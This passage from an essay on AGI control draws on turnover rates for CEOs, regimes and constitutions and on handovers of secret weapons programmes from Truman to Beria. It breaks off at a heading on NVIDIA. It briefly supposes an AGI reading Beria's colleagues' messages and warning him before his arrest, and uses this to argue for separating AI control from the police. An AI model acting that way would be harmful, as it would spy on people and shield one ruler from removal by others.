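| Chief executives | S&P 500 companies, 2025 (Russell Reynolds Associates) | Leaving the job for any reason | 12% a year, or about 8 years on average | 54% | 8% |
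| Founder chief executives | 212 US start-ups, late 1990s and early 2000s | Founder no longer runs the company | Half gone by year 3 | 31% | 1% |
| Autocratic regimes | 280 regimes, 1946–2010 (Geddes and colleagues) | Change in the group that leaders come from | Average 14 years | 70% | 24% |
| Parties in the White House | Ten spells, 1953–2025 | Another party takes the presidency | Average 7.2 years | 70% | 0% |
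| Listed companies | North America, 1950–2009 (Daepp and colleagues) | Company stops reporting sales | Half-life about 10 years | 71% | 25% |
| Constitutions | 792 worldwide, 1789–2006 (Elkins and colleagues) | Replacement or formal suspension | Half gone by age 18 | 82% | 46% |
| States | Those on the map in 1816 (Fazal) | State no longer exists | Half gone in about 200 years | 98% | 93% |

### How the rates can mislead

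Many averages count only the companies or leaders that have already gone. When Daepp and colleagues considered only companies that had both appeared and disappeared during their study, they got a half-life of about seven years. Including companies that were still going raised it to between 10 and 12 years. Counting only departures also makes averages for chief executives unstable, because a few long-serving leaders can distort the average in the year they leave. Chief executives who left S&P 500 companies in the first quarter of 2026 had served 11.8 years on average, according to Brady (2026), while those who left large companies worldwide in 2025 had served an average of 7.1 years, according to Russell Reynolds Associates.

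The risk also changes with time in the job. Hunt Scanlon's *CEO Turnover Surges as Boards Bet on First-Time Leaders* reports that nearly 40 per cent of chief executives in the S&P 1500, a broader index, leave within five years, and another 37 per cent leave before they reach ten. These figures imply that the yearly risk rises from about 10 per cent in the first five years to about 17 per cent in the next five. Differences in performance often become visible around years three to five, and boards are then more willing to act. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that boards don't dismiss people at random.

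The risk that a constitution will end also changes with its age, but it is less clear how. The 2007 paper found that the risk was highest at around 10 and 35 years. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the later book, in which the risk peaks once, at 15 years, when about 27 constitutions in 1,000 end each year. That figure looks too low, because if the risk never went above it, about 60 per cent of constitutions would survive to 19 years, not half.

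The formula probably underestimates how many organisations become very old. A constant risk with a half-life of 10 years would leave only 3 per cent of companies after 50 years, whereas one of the curves that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their data leaves about 10 per cent. These few survivors matter here because lock-in would mean lasting for generations.

Rates also change over time. Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015) put the risk that a listed US company would disappear within five years at 32 per cent, up from 5 per cent half a century earlier. Some of this increase may be an artefact of the data, which came from the financial database Compustat. Daepp and colleagues found that Compustat recorded almost no company deaths in its first 20 years, probably because it left out companies that had failed. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* shows that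 political regimes, too, were more likely to break down in some periods than in others.

Counting acquisitions as deaths makes more sense in a study of who controls an AGI than in one of whether an organisation's staff and technology survive, where it would be a mistake. In an acquisition, the buyer usually gains the power to give orders. But some companies in the data stopped reporting because they left the stock market, and their owners may have kept control throughout.

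The leading AI developers also differ greatly from the average listed company. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to survive longer, which should favour a company of Anthropic's size. But Anthropic has enormous commitments to suppliers, and it attracts government interest that a typical manufacturer doesn't. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. A rate calculated from thousands of companies is also a poor guide to what will happen to three or four.

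Leaders can also replace a constitution to stay in power. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also oversaw new constitutions that gave them more time in office. Each case lowers the average lifespan of constitutions, even though the same president stays in office for longer. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian under nearly all of them. Figures on how often leaders are replaced have a similar problem, since a dictator who hands power to his son is counted as leaving office although the family keeps control.

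### What the rates mean for the four views

Dictators have lasted about seven years on average and American presidents five and a half, so average tenures support the case for elections less than one might expect. The main difference is in very long tenures. About 6 per cent of dictators and over a third of monarchs would still be in power after 20 years, while no president would be. State control is therefore attractive mainly where the term limit holds, and Versteeg and her colleagues found that this is far from certain.

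Capricious control would be a greater worry under an elected government. Over a typical 20 years, three or four presidents would oversee an American AGI project, and the White House would change parties nearly three times. Each new president could reverse the last one's policy. But the state would almost certainly survive, so the project would be unlikely to end up without an owner.

Private companies have more turnover, because the chief executive can be replaced and the company itself can be acquired or fail. If the two risks were unrelated, only about 38 per cent of companies would still be independent and have the same chief executive after five years. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some chief executives leave because of a takeover and the calculation counts these cases twice. This supports the claim that private holders are replaceable. However, far more companies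 end through mergers and acquisitions than through bankruptcy, so a failing AI developer might well pass to a larger company. If this happened often enough, there would be fewer independent holders to restrain one another.

Turnover at a mission-led company can be far below the usual rate. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there after five years. If each had been as likely to leave as an ordinary chief executive, and had decided independently, the chance of this would have been only about 1 per cent. Their decisions were not independent, and before the listing they had strong financial reasons to stay, but the ordinary rate clearly doesn't fit them.

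If the founders left at the ordinary rate and nobody could join or inherit a place, their special share would begin to expire when only two remained, after about nine years on average. If founders instead stayed for 20 years on average, this would take about 22 years. Supporters can say that the arrangement gives the mission stable protection for a long time but not forever. Critics can say that 22 years is far too long to wait if the founders turn out to be wrong.

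The fourth view, that AGI would end turnover, predicts a break with all these rates, so they can't refute it. They do show how large the break would have to be. For a person or board to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of an AGI for 20 years, the hazard rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent a year. That is about a tenth of the rate at which people have ousted monarchs, and less than a twentieth of the rate at which chief executives leave large American companies. Among the groups in the table, only states have been that durable.

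## Secret weapons programmes across changes of government

Replacing a leader limits that leader's power only if the successor can take charge of whatever the leader was running. The closest precedent for a state handing over an AGI is the handover of a secret strategic programme. To take charge of such a programme, a new leader has to learn that it exists, understand what it can do and is about to do, and be able to change its course.

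### What Truman knew before he was president

Harry Truman became US president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. Truman had been vice-president for 82 days, and in that time Roosevelt had told him nothing about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb.

Truman had come across the Manhattan Project once before, as a senator leading a committee that investigated waste and corruption in war production. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, the site of the future Hanford plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility.

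Truman had heard a little about the project before Roosevelt died, although the department says he did not know it existed until then. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former Senate colleague, that the land was for a plant to make "a terrific explosion" for a secret weapon. But this was little more than a rumour, and he had stopped asking questions because the man responsible for the project told him to. Congressional oversight of a secret AGI project could fail in the same way, since legislators find it hard to refuse a trusted official who cites national security.

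### The first thirteen days

Stimson stayed behind after Truman's first cabinet meeting on the evening of 12 April. Truman recalled in his memoirs that Stimson mentioned a project to develop an explosive of "almost unbelievable destructive power" but did not feel free to say more, which left him puzzled. Stimson did not ask for a meeting to discuss it until 24 April. In the *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), he explained that he had not pursued the matter because of the pressure Truman was under.

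Time's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* gives a less flattering explanation, that Stimson and Groves were in no hurry because they knew the important choices had already been made. Both explanations may be true. The project had its money, staff and timetable, and did not need the president from day to day. The managers of such a programme have little reason to rush to brief a new leader, who might interfere.

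Stimson and Groves briefed Truman together on 25 April. In his three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson predicted that the weapon would be ready within four months and that one bomb could destroy a city. He also warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. Groves brought 23 pages on the project's history, factories, secrecy, raw materials and plans for using the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting took no more than 45 minutes. Groves remembered Truman constantly interrupting and complaining, "I don't like to read papers." Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new information in that time.

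### How much Truman decided

In the traditional account, which the Department of Energy gives, Truman decided to use the bomb on the advice of Stimson and a committee that Stimson had asked him to appoint, and then approved the directive of 25 July. The directive ordered the air force to attack Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed.

Wellerstein doubts much of this. He told Will Thomas in a *Q&A* (2026) for the American Institute of Physics that he has seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the directive. Stimson and General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved it, and may not have thought that Truman wanted or needed to. There is a similar gap in the evidence about the first test of the bomb, in July 1945. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, found nothing in the published histories to show that the question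 of approving it had reached Roosevelt or Truman. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

Truman took part in one choice of target, backing Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, a former capital. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one". In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein argues that Truman thought the choice was between a city and a military base, and that Hiroshima was the base. On this account, he learned that Hiroshima was a city only on 8 August, two days after the attack. He also did not know that a second bomb would follow within days, and the attack on Nagasaki was already under way.

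On 10 August, Groves reported that the plutonium for another bomb would be ready to ship within days. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt because he didn't like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein considers the order Truman's first informed major decision about the bomb. By that reckoning, Truman heard of the project on his first day, had a full briefing 13 days later, understood the plan after 118 days and took control of it after 120.

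Wellerstein's argument that Truman misunderstood where the bomb would fall relies heavily on a journal entry that might instead show Truman persuading himself, and Wellerstein admits making interpretive leaps. A reviewer for S-USIH, a society of intellectual historians, calls the argument his most original and most provocative. Even if Truman did misunderstand the target, he knew from Stimson's memo that the bomb could destroy a city. The claim that the existing plan went ahead because the new president didn't stop it needs much less evidence. Groves's testimony supports this claim, although he liked to stress his own importance.

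The halt shows that a president could redirect the programme once he understood it. Truman then gave the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency. When military leaders pressed him for access in July 1948, he told them the bomb "isn't a military weapon". Yet he also expanded production, and in 1950 he approved development of the hydrogen bomb. The law let a president transfer bombs to the armed forces, and Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, eventually transferred most of them. Keeping the weapons in civilian hands therefore depended on later presidents sharing Truman's restraint.

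### The agreement that the Americans couldn't find

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, discussed the bomb at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. They initialled a short note, or aide-memoire, on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project. It said the two countries would continue to collaborate fully, for military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to stop.

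After Roosevelt died, the responsible US officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, his 1944 agreement with Churchill on the atomic bomb. Someone had apparently filed Roosevelt's copy with naval papers, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, referred to ship parts. Secretary of War Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, which Churchill sent him, according to an editors' note to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

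In 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress had passed without knowing about the agreement. The Act created the civilian commission and stopped the exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* describes a freeze on technology transfer and a blanket rule that information on atomic energy was "born classified". Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it had it known of the wartime agreements, though he may have said this to please his guest. Britain regained close cooperation only in 1958.

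The missing paper can't be the whole explanation, because Truman's officials had the text about a year before he signed the Act. They also read Roosevelt's promises narrowly, and didn't think the United States was obliged to help Britain build its own plants. A new president inherits statutes and treaties, but a note initialled by two leaders binds mainly those leaders. A president's private assurance to an AI company about how the government will use its models might not outlast that president either. Two leaders who secretly agreed to restrain their AGI projects would have the same problem, and their successors might not know what they had agreed.

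### Eisenhower and the first hydrogen bomb

The next handover went much better. On 11 November 1952, a week after Eisenhower's election, the secretary of the Atomic Energy Commission, Roy Snapp, met him at a golf club in Augusta, Georgia. According to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Snapp carried a top-secret letter from Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, and a pistol under his jacket. The United States had just tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, code-named Mike. It exploded with the force of more than ten million tons of TNT, about 500 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island it stood on.

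Truman had asked Dean to tell Eisenhower at once, so Eisenhower knew ten weeks before he took office. Dean also offered a written report on the whole programme, but Eisenhower had nowhere to store secret papers. Snapp burned the letter, and Eisenhower asked the commissioners to brief him in New York the following week.

But the commission had carried out the test three days before the election. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, had thought the test should wait so that the next president could decide. Officials worried that a delay would look political, so they went ahead when they were ready. Eisenhower could still choose what to do with the hydrogen bomb, but the United States had already shown the world that one would work. An outgoing government with an AGI project could likewise finish a training run or put a new model into service in its last weeks, and the next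 government would have to deal with the result.

Eisenhower also heard first from the people who ran the programme, and they had a reputation to protect. The day after his inauguration, Representative Carl Durham told him about a long chronology in which congressional staff accused the commission of having been half-hearted about the hydrogen bomb. The staff had their own agenda, but they gave the new president a second account to compare with the official one. They could do so only because Congress had its own atomic energy committee with access to the secrets. A president who inherited an AGI would need a similar body outside the programme with access to its secrets.

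Eisenhower told Snapp that he saw no need to build "enough destructive power to destroy everything". Yet the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to about 20,000 during his presidency, partly because very large new factories were already under construction when he took office. But Eisenhower also chose to rely on nuclear weapons in place of larger armies, having noticed at Augusta that the weapons were getting cheaper. Even a well-informed leader with misgivings may decide to continue a weapons programme.

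### Standing orders from the previous president

Eisenhower had also told Snapp he worried that some junior officer might treat nuclear weapons like any others. In late 1959 he nevertheless approved instructions that let a few senior commanders use them on their own authority if an attack killed the president or left no time to consult him. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces what his successors did with this advance permission, known as predelegation.

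John F. Kennedy received a briefing on emergency procedures the day before his inauguration in January 1961. He also inherited instructions that gave others advance permission to use nuclear weapons without him. These were separate from the "Football", the satchel of nuclear plans that a military aide carries when the president travels, which supports the president's own authority to order a launch (National Security Archive, 2018). Ten days into the new presidency, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who couldn't reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

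In January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against predelegation, the practice of giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Fourteen months later he recommended that President Johnson approve new instructions that were "basically the same" as the existing ones. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found signs that some form of predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that it survived under the six presidents who followed Eisenhower.

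This was partly inertia, but the original reason still applied, since a surprise attack on Washington could have killed the president. Withdrawing the permission would have meant finding another way to guarantee retaliation. Secrecy also protected the permission from outside criticism. Burr (2001), an editor at the Archive, could publish Eisenhower's instructions only after an eight-year effort to get them declassified, more than 40 years after they took effect.

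An AGI could come with many such permissions. A previous holder might have let it defend a network, move money or disable an attacker's computers without asking anyone. Unless someone kept a full list, the next holder might learn about a permission only when the system used it.

### Bush, Obama and the attack on Iran's centrifuges

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes Olympic Games, an American and Israeli operation that began under George W. Bush. It used a computer worm to make the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant speed up or slow down until they broke, while the control room received signals that all was well. Bush met Barack Obama days before the inauguration in January 2009 and urged him to preserve the operation. Obama kept it going and expanded it.

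Obama also kept making decisions about the operation. Its architects briefed him every few weeks with a fold-out diagram of Iran's facilities, and he authorised each new step. In the summer of 2010 the worm escaped from Natanz and spread around the world, and security experts named it Stuxnet. Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" He said they didn't have enough information, but told them to continue for now. Within a week, another version of the worm had disabled almost 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 centrifuges.

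Sanger relied on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted Obama to look decisive. If their account is right, regular approval gave the president control over the operation's pace and targets, but less control over the code. One official told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the worm and that it was unclear whether the Americans had been involved. Software that two organisations can change is harder for a new leader to take over than a stock of bombs, because the leader also needs to know which version is running and who changed it. This would matter more with an AGI, because its developers would retrain it repeatedly.

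### Handovers in Britain, Pakistan and South Africa

After the Americans stopped sharing atomic information, a committee of six ministers in Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, without telling the full cabinet. When Churchill returned to power in October 1951, he was impressed and rather envious to find that Attlee had spent nearly £100 million on the programme without Parliament noticing.

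Churchill at first wanted Britain to have "the art rather than the article", meaning that it should know how to make atomic bombs but get the weapons themselves from the Americans. Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser, persuaded him to build them, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Churchill had the authority to stop the work, but the bomb was within a year of completion, most of the money had been spent, and the Americans weren't offering the help he hoped for.

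Benazir Bhutto had limited authority over Pakistan's nuclear programme when she became prime minister in December 1988. The army had ruled the country for most of the previous decade, and she took office on the understanding that the president and the army chief would keep control of nuclear policy. She later complained that they had withheld information from her. When she visited Washington in 1989, the director of the CIA briefed her in detail on her own country's programme. Some Pakistani officials later insisted that she knew more than she admitted, and she had a political reason to play down her role. But even on their account, she could not have redirected the programme against the army's wishes.

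South Africa, by contrast, gave up its nuclear weapons under a new president. It had built six and started on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989. He had known about the programme as energy minister, and in early 1990 he ordered its end. Staff dismantled the weapons by mid-1991 and shredded most of the documents. De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament in March 1993, a year before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal that it built itself, though some former Soviet republics gave up warheads they had inherited.

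De Klerk said that the threats to South Africa had receded and that the weapons hindered normal relations with the world. Critics suspect that he didn't want a black government to have them. His successors had no say in the decision to give up the weapons. The programme was small and secret, and few people outside it depended on it.

An outgoing government could try to delete an AGI before handing over power, as South Africa's last apartheid government dismantled its nuclear weapons. International inspectors could check for hidden uranium by comparing South Africa's remaining stock with its production records, since hidden uranium would leave a shortfall. Copying an AGI's weights leaves no shortfall, so inspectors could not use this method to confirm that every copy had been deleted.

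### What US law now requires at a handover

Truman's experience would be less likely today. The Presidential Transition Act of 1963, as amended, gives an incoming president's team money, offices and access to departments before the inauguration. A 2004 law requires outgoing officials to prepare a classified summary of specific threats, major military or covert operations and pending decisions on the use of force. The president-elect must receive it as soon as possible after the election. Candidates may also submit names for security clearance before the election, so that key appointees can start work promptly.

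In 2020 the official who had to recognise the winner waited until 23 November, and Joe Biden got his first daily intelligence briefing a week later. In 2022 Congress amended the law so that, if no candidate concedes within five days of an election, more than one can receive transition support until the result is clear. However, the daily briefing before inauguration is still a custom, and the outgoing president controls it.

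A president needs no security clearance, but appointees do. Donald Trump's team signed the agreement for FBI background checks only in December 2024, a month after he won. On his first day in office, he ordered immediate clearances lasting up to six months for officials whose checks were incomplete. This avoided a delay in the handover but gave officials access to secrets before their vetting was finished.

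These rules would help a new president take over a government AGI project, though perhaps not understand it. The summary only has to cover major operations and pending decisions, so it could leave out a permission that the previous president granted years before. A vice-president who takes over when a president dies gets no transition period, as happened with Truman. The law puts duties on government departments, but it doesn't require a company with an AGI to tell a president-elect what its unreleased models can do.

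### What changed in federal AI policy in January 2025

AI policy has already been through one change of party. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety tests, one of 78 Biden executive actions he cancelled in a single document. Three days later, he told officials to review everything done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

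Many of Biden's AI institutions and rules survived under Trump. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its staff kept working with the leading companies. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on how agencies use and buy AI, but kept chief AI officers in each agency and special precautions for high-risk uses. Biden's order opening federal land to data centres stayed in force until July, when Trump replaced it with one that had a similar aim. Trump also kept the main controls on selling advanced chips to China, at least at first, but dropped a broader chip export rule that Biden's officials had issued a week before leaving office.

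The change in the testing rules was abrupt but not entirely arbitrary. The Republican Party had argued for months that the order held back innovation and had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it, so voters had some warning. Still, the rules were revoked along with 77 unrelated measures. The parts that survived generally had staff, users or support in both parties. The reporting duty had little of any of these and was based only on a presidential order.

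### Momentum, and why an AGI might have less of it

Most of the weapons programmes continued because stopping them would have needed a decision and continuing did not. The Soviet bomb project continued after the deaths of Stalin and the police chief who ran it. Some arrangements also changed by drift, as when Eisenhower's emergency permission became lasting. Abrupt reversals were rare, and even South Africa's had a strategic reason. They may seem rare partly because a government can cancel a secret programme without outsiders hearing of it. Still, these cases suggest that states have been better at keeping strategic programmes going than at letting each new leader reconsider them.

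An AGI project would share some causes of this momentum, including secrecy, sunk costs and managers who know more than the president, but it might be easier to redirect. To change what the nuclear complex did, Eisenhower would have had to redirect factories, laboratories and thousands of people, who could have objected or slowed him down. If AI did most of the work in an AGI project, a president might redirect all of it by changing the AI's instructions. The project would then be as hard to end as a weapons programme, but its purpose could change as quickly as the testing rules did in 2025.

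A new leader would also have less time to learn. Truman's misunderstanding lasted nearly four months, but for most of that time there was no bomb to use, and after Nagasaki he had several days before the next one could be ready. An AGI already in service would be acting from the moment a new president took the oath. It could at least answer the president's questions for as long as they liked, whereas Groves and Stimson had 45 minutes with Truman. But its answers would be only as reliable as its training, which the previous holder had controlled. The president would want outside experts to question it too, with their security clearances ready before inauguration day.

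Congress could require each standing permission given to a government AGI to expire 30 days after a new president takes office, unless the president renews it in writing. This would force the kind of review that predelegation never got under Kennedy. Defensive permissions might lapse during a crisis, and a busy president might renew the whole list without reading it. But someone would have to draw up the list, and the new president could at least see what was on it.

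## What happens when a dictator or founder is suddenly gone

Truman became president within hours of Roosevelt's death, and nobody disputed his right to the office. Dictators often leave no agreed successor, and some founders don't either. If such a leader controlled an AGI and was suddenly gone, the people around them would have to settle who gave the AGI orders, and it would still be running while they did.

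### Dictators who die in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death seldom ends the dictatorship. They looked at all 79 autocratic rulers who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), they report that the same regime was still in power one year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When rulers left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43 per cent of regimes lasted another year. Coups took place in 6 per cent of the years in which a ruler died, compared with 32 per cent of the years in which a ruler left by other means.

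Even when a dictator's death brought down the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70 per cent of the time. Only about four deaths in 100 led to democracy by the following year.

The two political scientists argue that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind people who had chosen to support him. These people would probably lose their privileges if they fought each other, so they agree on a replacement. Islam Karimov, for example, ruled Uzbekistan from independence until he died in September 2016. The constitution said that the chairman of the Senate should take over, but power went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without any visible struggle.

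There is probably also a selection effect. Rulers who died in office had been in power for 16 years on average, while those who left in other ways had been in power for seven. A ruler who lasts 16 years has usually defeated his rivals, so his regime is already more stable than most when he dies. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a ruler died in his second year.

Highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army to manage the succession, collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for dictatorships with such institutions. A regime whose AGI took orders from only one person would be more like a personalised dictatorship.

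Most dictators who are forced out lose power to their own associates. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68 per cent) in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32. Long-serving rulers face different risks. In *After Putin* (2022), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied those who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power at some point after 1991. Death was the most common way they left power (31 per cent), followed by revolts (24 per cent). Coups removed only 10 per cent.

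### Whether the successor changes course

A regime can survive a ruler's death and still change direction. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the economy, so if growth changes consistently afterwards, the change of leader is probably the cause. They found large changes in growth, for better or worse, after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. The changes were largest where the autocrat ruled without parties or a legislature.

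Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to rise towards the end of a long reign and ease in the five years after it, especially when the ruler had concentrated power in his own hands. So when a dictator with an AGI dies, the same group might keep control of it but use it for different things. This could be a relief to the people living under them, but control would still be capricious, because how the AGI was used would depend on when one man died.

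Violent deaths seem to have larger political effects. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassinations that killed a leader with attempts that failed, because luck often decides whether a bullet hits. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an attempt. This is consistent with the finding on natural deaths, since an assassin can kill a ruler who still has active enemies and whose associates have made no plans, while an old ruler's illness gives his associates time to prepare.

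Foreign powers can also remove a ruler without removing the regime. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president two days later, and Maduro's party stayed in government. By the end of the month the legislature had changed the oil law to give private companies a larger role, a change the American government wanted. The United States had gained strong influence over what Venezuela's government did.

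### Why rulers avoid naming an heir

A ruler who names an heir makes a smooth succession after his death more likely, but may also be removed sooner. The heir needs allies, experience and some control over the army to succeed him, and an heir who has all of these can take power early. People who want favours will also start to court the heir, because the heir will outlast the ruler.

Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, tried to manage his succession by handing over power in stages. In 2019 he gave the presidency to an ally, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his former intelligence chief, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. Other members of the elite may also rebel against the choice of heir. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe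 when he seemed to be preparing for his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

Still, there is evidence that a clear line of succession protects rulers on balance. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to be overthrown where the eldest son inherited than where the crown went to a brother or the nobles elected the next king. A son could more easily wait to inherit because he was more likely to outlive the king than a brother close to the king's age was. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that succession rules made coup attempts less common in modern dictatorships, probably because ambitious insiders had more reason to wait their turn. But rulers who already feel secure may be more willing to adopt such rules, so the rules may not explain all of the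 difference.

With an AGI the dilemma would be sharper, because the credentials could be most of what an heir needed to take control. An heir who had them could do so in an afternoon, without first winning over any generals, but one who inherited only the office might find that the AGI didn't follow their orders.

Cryptographic methods can split the key among seven people so that any four can reconstruct it but any three learn nothing. The heir would then have no access until four keyholders agreed that the leader was dead. The same four could also agree to act while the leader was alive, so the leader would have to fear the keyholders. This is still an improvement, since a plot would require four people to trust one another, and any of them could betray it. The leader may disagree and could refuse to split the key.

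### Stalin, Beria and the bomb

Joseph Stalin had a stroke at his house outside Moscow on 1 March 1953. His guards were too frightened to enter his room for most of the day, and doctors did not reach him until the next morning. Several of the country's leading physicians were in prison, accused of plotting to kill Soviet leaders.

On the evening of 5 March, Stalin's colleagues met for about 40 minutes and divided up his powers. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government. Lavrenty Beria took charge of an enlarged interior ministry, which now included the secret police. Stalin died about an hour after the meeting ended.

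Beria had also run the nuclear project since August 1945 as chairman of the Special Committee, which controlled its laboratories, mines, factories and prison labour and produced the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. He now ran the police, the camps and the country's most powerful weapons programme. He moved quickly on policy. Within a month of Stalin's death the government announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and it released the doctors soon afterwards.

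Beria's colleagues feared that he would use the police against them. On 26 June they confronted him at a meeting in the Kremlin. The Kremlin guards answered to Beria, so Nikita Khrushchev and Malenkov had arranged for Marshal Georgy Zhukov and a group of army officers to wait in a nearby room with pistols. The officers arrested Beria and smuggled him out after dark, while army units moved into Moscow. He was shot in December.

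Soviet leaders dissolved the Special Committee, which ran the atomic bomb project, on 26 June 1953, the day they arrested its head, Lavrentiy Beria. They moved its work to a new ministry with a deliberately dull name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, and put Vyacheslav Malyshev, an experienced industrial manager, in charge. The physicist Igor Kurchatov remained the project's scientific director. On 12 August, 47 days after the arrest, his scientists tested the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon, which was more than 25 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

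The new leaders had known very little about this weapon. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway writes that Malenkov told the party's Central Committee in July that Beria had decided on the test without informing the committee or the government. Malenkov was trying to justify Beria's arrest, so he had reason to exaggerate Beria's secrecy. But Khrushchev later suggested that he too had known little. He told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that when he became party leader in September 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear power, he "couldn't sleep for several days".

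The project changed hands so easily in part because its staff worked for the state, not for Beria personally. They needed money, materials and signed orders, and Malyshev could provide all three. Beria's rivals could also get to him in person. He controlled the police and the bomb project but not the army, and he could not use an atomic bomb to defend himself in a meeting room.

An AGI could have read the messages of Beria's colleagues, noticed the officers' movements and warned him before the meeting where he was arrested. If it had also controlled the army's equipment, Zhukov might have had no force to bring. The lesson for a ruling group or a democracy is that whoever runs the AGI project should not also run the police, and that some armed force should be able to act without the AGI.

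The struggle continued after Beria's fall. Malenkov lost his post as head of government in February 1955, and Khrushchev survived an attempt to remove him in 1957 before his colleagues ousted him in 1964. The party kept control of the weapons throughout. Because the regime survived, it is easy to miss that it was often quite uncertain who could order their use.

### When a company loses its chief executive

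Chief executives also die without warning, which gives researchers a similar natural experiment. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell examined 240 unexpected deaths at listed American companies between 1950 and 2009. They found that share prices reacted much more strongly to the later deaths, whether by rising or falling. Investors apparently now think it matters more who runs a company, although they could be wrong.

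Jesus Salas found that share prices rose after the deaths of chief executives who had served for more than ten years and whose companies' shares had recently done badly. Such a rise suggests that investors thought the executive was doing harm and that the board would not act. This is evidence that executives can become entrenched even in ordinary companies, which are supposed to be able to replace them.

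Founders are harder to follow than other chief executives. UA.News' *Nvidia hires recruiting firm to find Huang's successor* reports figures from Spencer Stuart, a recruitment firm. Founders who were chief executives stayed for 21 years on average before leaving, and 45 per cent remained as chair. Of the chief executives who replaced founders between 2015 and 2022, 21 per cent left within two years, compared with 16 per cent of all new chief executives at S&P 1500 companies. The gap is fairly modest, but it may understate the difficulty of an unplanned succession, since many of these founders had chosen when to leave and remained available to help.

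A founder can also die without passing on the credentials. Gerald Cotten, who ran the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange Quadriga, died in December 2018, and the company said that only he had known how to reach most of its customers' money. The Ontario Securities Commission later concluded that much of the money was already gone because Cotten had been running a fraud. No one had found out while he was alive because he alone controlled the accounts. A founder who was the only person able to inspect or retrain an AGI could hide a great deal in the same way.

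### NVIDIA's eleven days without Jensen Huang
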